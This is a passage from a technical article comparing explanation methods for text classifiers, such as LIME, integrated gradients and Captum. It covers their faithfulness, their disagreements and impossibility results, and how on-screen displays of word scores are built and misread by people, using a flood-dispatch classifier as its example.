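|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
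| LIME, words replaced by a placeholder | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| LIME, words deleted | 0.96 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Gradient length is the simplest of these methods. It squares the gradients for every number in a token's embedding, adds the squares and takes the square root. On BERT it found the planted tokens almost every time. Averaging the gradients instead, so that positive and negative ones can cancel out, cut the score to between 0.34 and 0.46. But gradient length can't be negative, so it would show a dispatcher that "trapped" mattered but not whether it counted for or against the class.

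The results for integrated gradients are more worrying for Captum users, because the library's default baseline for embeddings is zero vectors. When a single token decided BERT's answer, integrated gradients with that baseline ranked the token first less than half the time. A baseline of mask tokens did much better. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made almost no difference, so the problem was the baseline, not the precision of the calculation. The zero baseline worked very well on the LSTM, so a developer can't assume that a method tested on one kind of network will work on another.

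LIME was reliable for single tokens on both networks but missed many of the two-token rules. Bastings and colleagues also recorded how far down the ranking a reader would have to go to see every planted token. For full film reviews and the rule in which one token needs another, the average was 97 places for LIME on BERT and 2 for gradient length. LIME often ranked one token near the top and the other far below. A screen with room for ten words would then show one token without the other, and the reader could not tell that it mattered only in combination.

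This test seems the most convincing of the three because the right answer is known. But it covers only an extreme case, in which one or two invented tokens alone determine the label. Most predictions probably depend on many weaker clues, and a method that finds a decisive token may still score twenty moderate ones inaccurately. The experiments also used only two-class English tasks and a single trained copy of each classifier.

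### Comparing with words people marked

In some text collections, people have marked the words that justify each label. Checking whether a method gives these words the highest scores is easy, but it measures plausibility. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier would fail this test because it gave weight to "Posting" and "Host", even though it correctly showed that the classifier relied on the wrong words.

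Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, measured both how faithful explanations are to the classifier and how well they agree with people. They explained the predictions of BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network on three tasks: judging whether one sentence contradicts another, classifying sentiment in film reviews, and classifying sentiment in tweets. To test faithfulness, they masked the highest-scoring 10% of words, then 20% and so on, and measured how quickly the classifier's performance fell. A classifier's explanations could do well on one measure without doing well on the other.

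The study's overall score averages five properties, each scaled from 0 to 1. Three are faithfulness, agreement with people, and how well the word scores reflect the classifier's confidence. The other two are whether similar activity inside the network leads to similar explanations, measured across classifiers and across texts. These are the results for BERT.

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
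|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gradient times input, length | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

A gradient method ranked first in seven of the nine combinations of network and task, and LIME ranked first in the other two. Gradient methods also scored best on faithfulness alone. LIME and Shapley value sampling better reflected the classifier's confidence, which makes sense because both work from changes in its output.

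LIME's worst result was on film reviews with the LSTM, where it scored 0.23 and random scores got 0.34. The reviews averaged 835 tokens, and the LSTM was poor at the task. Oddly, random scores also beat Shapley value sampling on film reviews with BERT. That casts some doubt on the method for long texts, but also on an overall score on which random numbers get 0.52.

The 2020 study did not include integrated gradients, and its classifiers are now old. More recent comparisons still use fairly similar ones. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 model with 149 million parameters, to examine whether LIME, integrated gradients and other methods favour certain words or positions. *DeepFaith* (2025) tested LSTMs and small transformers, the same type of network as BERT. It reports that its new method was more faithful than every other method tested, including LIME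 and integrated gradients, on film reviews, and matched the best of them on news.

New methods tend to perform best in the papers that introduce them, as FRED did. Results from the two studies that didn't propose their own scoring method both favoured plain gradients for BERT. None of this work shows how faithful the scores are when the classifier is a large language model, which is increasingly common.

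### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different scores to the words of the same text. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, four methods scored the words of a film review sentence for the same BERT classifier. "Eastwood" got the highest score from gradient length, the lowest from LIME and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could have found support for either answer, depending on the method.

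Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, measured how common this is. They used Captum to explain 500 texts from each of five tasks and compared how the methods ranked all the tokens. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if two methods rank every pair of tokens in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs, as two random rankings would on average.

The average tau was 0.11 for DistilBERT, which means agreement on about 55% of pairs, and 0.43 for an LSTM, or 71%. LIME and integrated gradients agreed somewhat more than average on short film review sentences, with a tau of 0.29 for DistilBERT and 0.50 for the LSTM. On full reviews, the figures were 0.10 and 0.65. The disagreement would probably look smaller on a screen, since most tokens in a long review have scores near zero and their order means little. LIME's run-to-run variation also lowers agreement.

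*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared the top 11 words in different methods' explanations of an LSTM that sorted news by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top words were in the same place in both lists. This measure is strict, but two lists of the same 11 words in random order would score 9% on average. LIME's full rankings were closer to those of the other methods, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.6. In text summarisation, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found the opposite pattern. LIME was the outlier, and its correlations with two other methods were only 0.10 and 0.15.

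Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction in their work. In a separate survey, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

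One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan, one showing bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and the other showing it counting against. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction only with the first. That means choosing the more plausible explanation and then using it as a reason to trust the model. If the model really did treat bankruptcy as a point in the applicant's favour, the second explanation was more useful because it was accurate.

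The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. With "positive" as the target class, leave-one-out gave "good" a score of −0.1 in "not good", while LIME gave it +0.15. Both scores are correct because the methods measure different things. Neely and colleagues similarly argue that a whole ranking compresses a model's behaviour so much that several different rankings may be equally faithful. They object to judging a new method by how closely it matches an established one. By that standard, at most one of the methods they tested could be good for DistilBERT.

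Still, the fact that the methods measure different things doesn't excuse every disagreement between them. When a single planted token decides the label, almost any sensible measure of what the classifier used should rank that token first. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline did so only 29% of the time for BERT on short sentences. Its scores may have correctly measured contributions relative to a row of zero vectors, but a developer or dispatcher would have no use for that information.

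Agreement between two methods is also weak evidence that their scores match what the classifier uses. In the example with "trapped" and "water", LIME and integrated gradients gave the same scores, and both gave half the credit to a word the classifier had not used.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

Some of these failures are unavoidable for a whole family of methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that scores from these methods cannot be guaranteed to beat random guessing on questions such as "Would the output rise if this input increased a little?"

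The theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear here means that when the output is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, each input gets the score it would have had alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

An invented example shows why they cause trouble. Two flood classifiers look only at how often a message contains "help", and give these probabilities for "rescue".

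| Times "help" appears | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Classifier B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Suppose a message contains "help" three times, and the baseline is a message without it. Classifiers A and B both give 0.5 for each message, so every complete and linear method must give "help" a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. But adding "help" once more would raise the probability in classifier A and lower it in classifier B. Someone who sees only the zero score can't tell which classifier they are dealing with, or conclude that the word has no effect.

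Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for any score and any two kinds of behaviour near the input, provided the models can be complex enough, as neural networks can. So any rule a user applies to the scores will fail on some pair of models. If a rule is guaranteed to recognise models with a rising output at least 70% of the time, its guaranteed rate for models with a falling output can be no higher than 30%, and a biased coin could match both rates.

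The theorem's guarantee covers only the worst case, so the scores may still be useful for the classifier a town actually has. They are correct for linear models. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, because LIME's scores need not be complete. It also assumes inputs that can vary continuously or at least take more than a few values. A word is either present or absent, so the proof doesn't directly cover what happens if "trapped" is deleted. It does apply to the numbers inside an embedding, but a small change to one of those doesn't correspond to any change of wording.

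The accompanying experiments used five tabular datasets, three image datasets and no text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in nearly all of them. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. These results are a good reason for caution with text classifiers, but they don't measure how badly the scores do on text.

A different theorem, in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), shows that one additive score per input cannot represent even a much simpler function in which a single group of inputs is correlated. Scores for groups of inputs can represent it. Similarly, no pair of scores for "not" and "good" reproduced all four of the toy classifier's outputs.

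Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model directly. For continuous inputs, this can take many runs. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 runs to find out whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs, with over 90% reliability. A dispatcher's question usually takes far fewer. To find out whether "trapped" affected the label, the software can delete or replace the word and run the classifier once more.

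### Text the classifier has never seen

Even that extra run has a weakness, because removing a word may make the message ungrammatical. LIME relies on texts with many more words missing, such as "my trapped in the the water". The classifier was trained on whole messages, which didn't teach it how to handle fragments. It still returns a probability for each one, and LIME fits its scores to those probabilities.

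Deletion tests have the same problem. If removing the highest-scoring words changes the prediction, those words may have mattered, or the remaining text may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

Bastings and colleagues report that, for BERT, LIME usually found more of the planted tokens when it replaced words with the "unknown word" token than when it deleted them or used the mask token. They suggest this is because BERT had met the unknown-word token, but not the mask token, while learning the task. The standard LIME package deletes words by default, and deletion did worst of the three on average.

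Another option is to fill the gaps with real words. One version of FRED replaces each removed word with a random word of the same part of speech and, where possible, the opposite sentiment, so "great service" might become "slow service". On restaurant reviews this did no better than masking, with a comprehensiveness of 0.542 compared with 0.548. The test isn't quite fair, because Lopardo and colleagues also used masks to measure comprehensiveness. They also considered having BERT fill the gaps, which is an option in Anchors, another explanation tool. Using BERT made Anchors ten times slower, and the resulting sentences were often still meaningless.

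### Letting a language model fill the gaps

Larger language models write much better sentences. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses one to produce LIME's perturbed texts. As in ordinary LIME, a row of ones and zeros determines which words stay. The language model must keep the words marked 1 unchanged and replace the others with new text.

For half of the texts, it is instructed to choose new words that leave the predicted class unchanged, and for the other half, words that push the text towards a different class. The flood message might become "my neighbour is resting in the attic and the water is rising". A linear surrogate then produces the word scores, as in LIME, but from 20 texts instead of 5,000. For a 20-word sentence, that is one text for each score to be estimated.

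Mihaila and colleagues tested this on BERT classifiers with 150 texts, 50 each from SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts) and CoLA (sentences that are or aren't acceptable English). They used only texts the classifier had labelled correctly. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a word people marked as important gets a higher score than a word they didn't mark. Random scores would give 0.5.

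| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three, scoring between 34% and 135% above LIME. But it beat integrated gradients on SST-2 by only 0.016, measured on 50 sentences. Its result ranged from 0.655 to 0.697 depending on how it weighted its texts, and fell to 0.578 with GPT-4.1 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Integrated gradients also did better on SST-2 and HateXplain by a second measure, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The two methods therefore seem about level on SST-2.

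The comparison with LIME has a bigger problem. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's low results to broken text. But if broken text had only added noise to the word scores, LIME's results would be near 0.5. They are far below that on two of the collections because LIME systematically gave the marked words lower scores than the rest. Reversing the sign of every word score would have raised its results to 0.664 on HateXplain and 0.745 on CoLA, well above LIME-LLM's.

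A likely cause is the target class. By default, the Lime package explains class 1. In the usual numbering, class 1 is "acceptable" for CoLA and "normal" for HateXplain, but the test used only unacceptable sentences and only hateful or offensive posts. Words that made a sentence unacceptable would then correctly get negative scores and end up at the bottom of the ranking. For SST-2, class 1 is "positive" and half of the sentences were negative, so the errors would roughly cancel out and give a result near 0.5, which is what LIME got.

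This explanation fits all three results, but it is still a guess because the paper doesn't state which class LIME explained. The paper also gives LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, which is not the default for text. Until someone repeats the comparison with the target class set explicitly, the gains of 34% to 135% are poor evidence that broken text is what limits LIME's performance.

LLiMe, a 2025 method by Angiulli and colleagues, also uses a language model but lets it paraphrase the text freely. Mihaila and colleagues reasonably object that this changes too many things at once, so the surrogate can't show which change affected the prediction. In a test by Mihaila and colleagues, whose LIME-LLM competes with LLiMe, LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrasing. LLiMe took 11 hours to process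 the 150 texts, while LIME-LLM took 58 minutes, or 23 seconds per text. At LIME-LLM's rate, explaining the town's 2,000 flood messages one after another would take nearly 13 hours.

Most importantly, this experiment measures how well the scores agree with words that people marked. That is plausibility, although the paper often calls it fidelity. For SST-2 and CoLA, it is also unclear whether people chose the words themselves. The main text describes two people labelling the words independently, but an appendix describes them checking labels that a language model had produced.

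A language model could also make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. It can predict fairly well which words people consider important, and LIME-LLM targets words such as strong sentiment terms to try to change the class. If a classifier had learned to rely on "Posting", a method like this might focus on words that seem more relevant and miss it. Planting a shortcut in the classifier, as Bastings and colleagues did, would show whether this happens, but Mihaila and colleagues did not run that test.

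## From scores to the screen

An attribution method returns a list of numerical scores. To turn it into something a dispatcher can read, a developer has to decide how to combine word pieces, which scores to leave out, how to scale the rest and what colours to use. These decisions can change which word appears to matter most.

Suppose the flooded town's classifier labels the message "Reporting neighbour stranded upstairs" as "information only" with a probability of 0.80. The developer runs integrated gradients with that class as the target. The baseline replaces each token's embedding with a zero vector, and the classifier gives the same class a probability of 0.33 for this baseline, so the scores must add up to the difference, 0.47. These numbers are invented.

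### Joining word pieces

The classifier's software splits "neighbour" into "neigh" and "bour", and "stranded" into "strand" and "ed". Each piece gets its own score, but the dispatcher needs one score per word. Three simple rules for combining the scores give different results.

| Word | Scores of its pieces | Sum | Mean | Furthest from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
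| neighbour | +0.08, +0.08 | +0.16 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| stranded | −0.14, +0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| upstairs | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Each rule puts a different word first. Adding the pieces' scores puts "neighbour" first, and averaging them puts "Reporting" first. Taking the most extreme score puts "stranded" first, which counts against the prediction.

For integrated gradients and Shapley values, adding the scores of a word's pieces is the easiest rule to defend, because the word scores still add up to the change in the classifier's output. Averaging halves the score of "neighbour" only because the software split the word in two. Adding works less well for scores that can't be negative, such as gradient length, because it favours words with many pieces. With feature ablation, the developer can avoid having to combine scores by replacing all the pieces of a word at once.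 The standard LIME package avoids it too, because it deletes whole words.

InseeFrLab's tutorial for torchTextClassifiers, a package from the French statistics office, uses a fourth rule. Its example code gives every character the score of its token and then averages over the characters in the word, so longer tokens count for more. "Stranded" would get −0.095, because "strand" has six letters and "ed" only two. The code then prints a bar with one block for every full 0.025 of score, which gives "Reporting" four blocks and "neighbour" three. Negative scores get no bar, so "Stranded" would look like a word with no effect unless the reader noticed the minus sign on the number beside it.

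### Two screens from the same scores

The markers at the start and end of the text also have scores, here +0.30 and +0.02. Developers will usually want to hide these markers because nobody typed them. But the markers account for 0.32 of the total of 0.47, and the four words for only 0.15, so a screen that shows only the words leaves out most of the total.

Scaling comes next, because a score of 0.16 is barely visible on a colour scale that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose two developers start from the same list of token scores:

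- The first adds the pieces, drops the markers, divides by the largest remaining score and colours every word.
- The second averages the pieces, divides by the largest score of all, which belongs to the start marker, and only then drops the markers. Words that end up between −0.2 and 0.2 stay uncoloured.

| Word | First screen | Second screen |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | +0.75, medium green | +0.40, pale green |
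| neighbour | +1.00, full green | +0.27, very pale green |
| stranded | −0.63, medium red | −0.17, uncoloured |
| upstairs | −0.19, very pale red | −0.10, uncoloured |

A dispatcher may think that "stranded" should have sent the message to "rescue". On the first screen, the word seems to have had some weight, but other words outweighed it, while on the second it seems to have had no effect. The dispatcher would report a different fault depending on the screen, although the classifier and the token scores are the same.

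Dividing by the largest score also hides how much the words changed the prediction. If every score were ten times smaller, the first screen would look the same. A message whose scores add up to 0.05 could still appear in bright colours.

A fixed colour scale makes different messages comparable. DIANNA, another Python library for explaining models, uses a range of −1 to 1 by default. But most words in a long text will then look nearly white. If the scores are in logits, some may also exceed 1, and the colours cannot show by how much.

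### Showing fewer words

Long texts have too many scores to show, so developers often keep only the largest. If the town's screen had room for two words and used the sums, it would show "neighbour" and "Reporting". Both support the prediction, so the dispatcher would see no evidence against it. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) mentions a better option for LIME, showing the top few words for and against the prediction. With one word from each side, the screen would show "neighbour" and "stranded".

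It also helps to tell readers when a display leaves out features. ELI5's text table does this with one line for the omitted positive features and another for the omitted negative ones.

Some displays use each score only to decide whether to highlight the word. Ozyegen, Kabe and Cevik (2021) tried this in *Word-level Text Highlighting of Medical Texts for Telehealth Services* for an online service where patients write to doctors. They trained classifiers to sort conversations into six categories, such as skin problems and pregnancy, and ran LIME on the patients' messages. They highlighted the words whose scores passed a hand-picked cut-off of 0.005.

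The words LIME highlighted were compared with words that annotators had marked under guidelines written by doctors. With the better of two classifiers, 31% of the highlighted words were also marked by the annotators, and LIME found 61% of all the marked words. A network trained directly on marked messages reached 81% and 84% on the same measures. LIME did badly partly because it missed dates and numbers, which the doctors wanted to see.

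LIME may still have explained the classifier well, since a date can matter to a doctor without helping to decide whether a conversation is about skin. But the doctor can't tell whether a plain yellow mark means "this is medically important" or "this affected the category". Ozyegen and colleagues left a test with real doctors to future work.

A cut-off can also discard information that the classifier needs. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that sorts DNA sequences into four groups, including bacteria and viruses. They trained a second network to score each token's importance from 0 to 1, then weakened lower-scoring tokens more. Accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 99.1% for the full sequences, but fell to 76.4% when they rounded each score to 0 or 1. The effect may be larger or smaller for ordinary language, but the example shows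 that tokens of middling importance can matter a great deal together.

### LIME's default page

The standard LIME package can produce a web page with a bar chart of the top classes' probabilities, a bar chart of word scores for each class the developer chose to explain, and the text with the scored words highlighted. The page highlights every occurrence of a scored word, even if only one affected the classifier.

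In the two-class example from LIME's documentation, blue words indicate atheism and orange words indicate Christianity. This is a sensible choice because each colour stands for a named class, so the reader doesn't need to know which class was the target or what a minus sign means.

The page doesn't show how well the explanation fits the classifier, although Ribeiro and colleagues proposed giving users an estimate. LIME's reference pages list no option for showing users R² or the surrogate's prediction, but one setting prints the surrogate's prediction for the developer.

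It doesn't show variation between runs either, because it presents only a single run. A word that would disappear in the next run looks just as reliable as one that would always rank first.

Anyone can read the highlighted words in a LIME text explanation, but a reader who doesn't know about the ten-word limit, the random sampling or the hidden fit can easily mistake the page for a complete and exact account. Sokol and Flach's fact sheet on LIME therefore seems too generous in describing these explanations as suitable for any audience, with no knowledge of machine learning required.

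### What green means in Captum's table

Captum's display for text is a table with one row per text and five columns. According to Captum's source code, they contain:

1. the true label
2. the predicted label, with a probability
3. the attribution label, which is meant to name the target class
4. the attribution score, which is meant to be a total for the text
5. the text itself, with a green background for positive scores and a red one for negative scores

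Evidence against a class looks slightly weaker than equal evidence for it, because a score of −1 gets a red with a lightness of 60%, while a score of 1 gets a darker green with a lightness of 50%. Scores within about 0.02 of zero appear white, and scores above 1 or below −1 get the same colour as 1 or −1. Padding stays in the text as "#pad". The code stores the convergence delta with each row but never prints it, so a reader cannot see whether the calculation was accurate.

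The *Captum* paper shows a version of this table for six short film reviews. According to its caption, green tokens support the predicted class and red tokens count against it. That works for the three reviews the classifier predicted to be positive. The other three, including "It was a horrible movie", have the predicted label "neg" but the attribution label "pos". A green word in those reviews supports the negative prediction if the caption is right, but counts against that prediction if the attribution label is right.

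The code in Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial with nearly the same reviews, supports the attribution label. Its classifier outputs a single raw score, which rises as a review looks more positive. Integrated gradients explains that score whatever the prediction, and the code writes "pos" as the attribution label in every row. Green therefore always means "towards positive", and a red "horrible" helped produce the negative prediction, which is the opposite of what the caption implies. The paper's table has columns for infidelity and max-sensitivity that the tutorial lacks, so the code behind the two can't be identical, but both use the label "pos" throughout.

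A developer could make the caption true by reversing the signs of the scores for reviews predicted to be negative and changing their attribution label to "neg". Captum won't detect the mistake, because it prints the developer's label without checking it against the scores.

The tutorial's table can also mislead a reader. It gives the predicted label for "That is a terrible movie" as "neg (0.07)". The 0.07 is the probability of "positive", so the classifier is 93% sure that the review is negative, but a reader could take it for a very unsure negative prediction. The paper seems to have corrected this, because for "I've never watched something as bad" it gives "neg (0.78)" where the tutorial gives "neg (0.22)", and the two numbers add up to 1.

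The attribution score can also mislead. The tutorial divides each review's token scores by the square root of the sum of their squares and then adds them up, so the total no longer equals the change in the classifier's output. For a review of seven tokens, the total can be anything from about −2.6 to 2.6, and since each review has its own divisor, the totals aren't comparable between rows. The same scaling makes long texts look pale. If 100 tokens had equal scores, each would be scaled to 0.1 and get only a faint tint.

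Other developers have reused the colours but left out some of the information Captum shows with them. A demo on Hugging Face copied Captum's table into a web page, with the legend off by default and the attribution score removed. Miribel's *Word importances* provides a similar function for web apps, which takes only a list of words and a list of scores. Unless the developer adds the class and its probability separately, the reader sees green and red words but can't tell which class they are evidence for or against.

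Captum Insights has been retired, so only the static table remains, and readers can't switch it from the class the developer chose.

### Displays for a particular job

When a classifier makes several decisions about one text, colour can show which decision a word affected. Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, use colour this way in a prototype for safety planning in highway construction. Their software codes written accident reports by event, source of the event, nature of the injury and part of the body. It deletes one word at a time and highlights the words whose removal most reduces the probability of the chosen code.

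Each category has its own colour. In the example, "burns" has the colour for the nature of the injury and "face" the colour for the part of the body. A coloured border marks a word that also influenced another category. Unlike Captum's colours, these show what a word is evidence for, but they don't show how strong the evidence is, and words that counted against a code don't appear.

The highlighted words look reasonable, which makes the explanation plausible but is not enough to support Smetana and colleagues' conclusion that the models are genuinely reading the report. The classifier coded the event as a roadway incident involving a vehicle, based on words like "machine" and "struck", but the highlights also include "natural gas line" and "explosion". If a machine struck a gas line and caused an explosion, the roadway code may well be wrong, and the highlights would make it look justified.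 The prototype has not yet been tested with users.

Commercial products offer similar displays. DataRobot's documentation describes one that scores short phrases as well as single words. Such a display can reveal a bias, for example if a neighbourhood's name keeps lowering the score for "rescue". The documentation says customers can use it to confirm that a model contains no undesired bias, but the display can't confirm this, because the next message may contain a name that nobody has checked.

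### Right-to-left scripts

Words in charts have often been unreadable in right-to-left languages. SHAP and LIME can both draw their bar charts with Matplotlib, the standard Python plotting library, which until recently drew Arabic and Hebrew letters in the wrong order. It also failed to join the letters of Arabic, Persian and Urdu, which change shape depending on the letters next to them.

Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, measured the damage to words drawn as chart labels, using 200 words per language from explanations of hate speech and offensive language classifiers. They drew each word as a label, read it with text recognition software, and counted the corrections needed to recover the original. The character error rate is the number of corrections divided by the length of the word, so 0 is perfect and a rate near 1 means the software recovered almost none of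 the word.

| Language | Old Matplotlib, default | Old Matplotlib, common fix | New Matplotlib, default | New Matplotlib, common fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The old version of Matplotlib is 3.10.8 and the new one is 3.11.0, from June 2026. The common fix replaces each letter with the right joined form and reverses their order before passing the word to Matplotlib. This worked for three of the languages but not for Urdu. Urdu readers usually expect a sloping style called Nastaliq, and the Nastaliq font in the test lacks the ready-made letter forms that the fix needs.

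The new version already puts the letters in the right order, so applying the fix puts them in the wrong order again. A town that had repaired its Arabic charts this way would find them unreadable after an upgrade, with no error message. Zia and Malik's own package gave the same results with both versions, including 0.361 for Urdu and 0.136 for Hebrew. The remaining errors come mostly from the recognition software, which makes about as many mistakes on correctly drawn words in those languages.

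The test used software instead of human readers, and it covered only charts. LIME's web page and Captum's table let the browser draw the text, which may avoid the problem. But a display would still have to join pieces of Arabic words before showing them, because a piece has no correct form of its own. Even with legible words, the charts would still run from left to right, with the label on the side that Arabic readers reach last.

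### Colour blindness and screen readers

Captum uses red and green, which are hard to tell apart for people with the most common kinds of colour blindness. To them, evidence for and against a class may look much the same. LIME's blue and orange are safer, as are the red and blue that DIANNA uses by default.

There is no standard colour for positive or negative scores. LIME's two-class example uses blue for negative scores, while DIANNA's colour scale uses it for positive ones. Someone who switches between the tools could mistake positive scores for negative ones, and vice versa. A plus or minus sign next to each word would prevent this.

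It would also help people who use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud. Captum's table contains the words as ordinary text but shows their scores only as background colours, so a blind user would hear the message with no explanation. Zia and Malik's package draws each chart label as an image, which a screen reader can't read. They note that Arabic and Persian labels drawn by the new Matplotlib itself don't have this drawback.

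### Showing how uncertain a score is

If a developer runs LIME several times, the screen can show a range for each score instead of a single value. Here are invented results of ten runs on the message about the neighbour trapped in the attic, with "information only" as the target class.

| Word | Average score | Range over ten runs | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| trapped | −0.30 | −0.32 to −0.28 | strongly against |
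| attic | −0.05 | −0.07 to −0.03 | weakly against |
| rising | +0.01 | −0.01 to +0.03 | unclear |

A bar chart can show the range as a thin line across the end of each bar. Coloured text has no room for that line, but it can show words like "rising", whose sign depends on chance, in grey so that the dispatcher doesn't read anything into the sign. The screen can also grey out any word whose sign changes with the kernel width or the baseline.

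Fit is harder to show to someone who has never heard of R², and a high R² can be misleading, as it was for "not good". Such a reader can more easily compare the surrogate's and the classifier's predictions for the original text, shown side by side. If the two differ by more than some limit, the software could hide the colours and display a note that no reliable explanation is available for this message.

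Sokol and Flach recommend measuring the surrogate's error in three places: around the text, around the nearest point where the classifier's prediction changes, and over a whole dataset. The second matters to a dispatcher who wants to know what would have changed the message's label to "rescue". All three are probably more useful to the developer deciding whether to install LIME than to the person reading the screen.

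The convergence delta should also be shown only to the developer. In Captum's film review tutorial it was never above 0.0007, and a dispatcher would gain nothing from seeing that. Showing how the scores add up would be more useful. For "Reporting neighbour stranded upstairs", the screen could start with 0.33 for an empty message, add 0.15 for the four words and 0.32 for the hidden markers, and end at 0.80. The dispatcher would then see that the coloured words account for less than a third of the increase.

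## How people read highlighted words

Even if the scores for the flood message are right and the screen displays them accurately, the dispatcher may misjudge how strongly the colours mark a word, or judge that correctly but draw a conclusion the scores don't support. Experiments on text have measured the first mistake directly. Evidence on the second comes mostly from theory and from studies of other kinds of data.

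### Rating a coloured word

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed short sentences from online reviews to 50 crowd-workers with no special training. Each word had a red background, and a deeper red meant that the word had more influence on a sentiment classifier. Each worker rated one word in each of 150 sentences, from 1 to 7, for how important they thought it was to the model, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

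The scores were random so that any shade could appear on any kind of word, which meant no single rating could be right or wrong. But if people read only the colours, any two words with the same shade should get about the same rating.

The shade had by far the largest effect, so people did broadly take in what the colours conveyed. Several other things also changed the ratings:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, after which the ratings fell again. A longer word has a larger patch of colour, which may explain the rise.
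- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings rose as people worked through the 150 sentences, and were still rising at the end. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people start cautiously, to leave room for stronger cases.
- A word got a lower rating if other words in its sentence had deeper shades.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones.

People evidently judged shades against each other, and some said so in their comments. Whether this is a mistake depends on the display's colour scale. The experiment used the same scale for every sentence, but Captum's film review tutorial gives each review its own, so comparing shades within a review is the only sensible way to read them there. A dispatcher can't know how to read the shades without being told which kind of scale the screen uses.

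The effect of positive and negative words is more worrying, because it suggests that people mixed their own opinion of a word with what the colour showed. One participant rated a full stop only 3 out of 7 "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they couldn't see why it would matter. A reader who discounts implausible highlights will miss faults like the newsgroup classifier's use of "Posting" and "Host".

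Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, German sentences and a supposed fact-checking system, and collected 3,750 ratings. Word length, sentence length and the number of sentences already seen mattered again. Capital letters, a word's position and its grammatical role also mattered. When the effects are converted to the seven-point scale, a word written entirely in capitals was rated about one point higher than a lower-case word of the same shade, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. A capital first letter added about a quarter of a point. Numerals were rated nearly a point higher than punctuation marks, perhaps because numbers matter when people check facts themselves.

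These experiments used a single colour for importance, so they didn't test whether people understand green and red as evidence for and against a class, which is probably harder.

### Correcting the colours

If the distortions are predictable, software could adjust the colours to cancel them. Schuff and colleagues built such a correction from the statistical model they had fitted to the English ratings. The model predicts how important a word will seem from its shade, its length, its sentence and the other factors. The bias for a word is then

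bias = predicted importance in this sentence − predicted importance of the same shade in a fixed reference context

The software makes the word slightly paler if the bias is positive and slightly deeper if it is negative. It goes through the sentence many times, because changing one word's shade changes how the others rank.

The alternative to highlighting was a bar chart with one bar per word. Every bar has the same width, so a long word gets no more colour than a short one with the same score, and readers can compare each bar with the fixed top and bottom of the chart.

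Sixty new participants each rated 50 sentences with plain colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars, for a total of 9,000 ratings. This time the importance scores came from integrated gradients. Bars almost completely removed the effect of word length. Corrected colours replaced it with a different effect of word length that was just as distorting.

The correction flattened the rise in ratings over time, but this is a modest success because the rise with plain colours wasn't statistically significant in this experiment. Neither corrected colours nor bars fixed most of the other distortions, including the tendency to judge shades by their rank in the sentence. Corrected colours raised ratings overall by a little under one point and bars lowered them by a little under half a point, but the experiment doesn't show which level is right.

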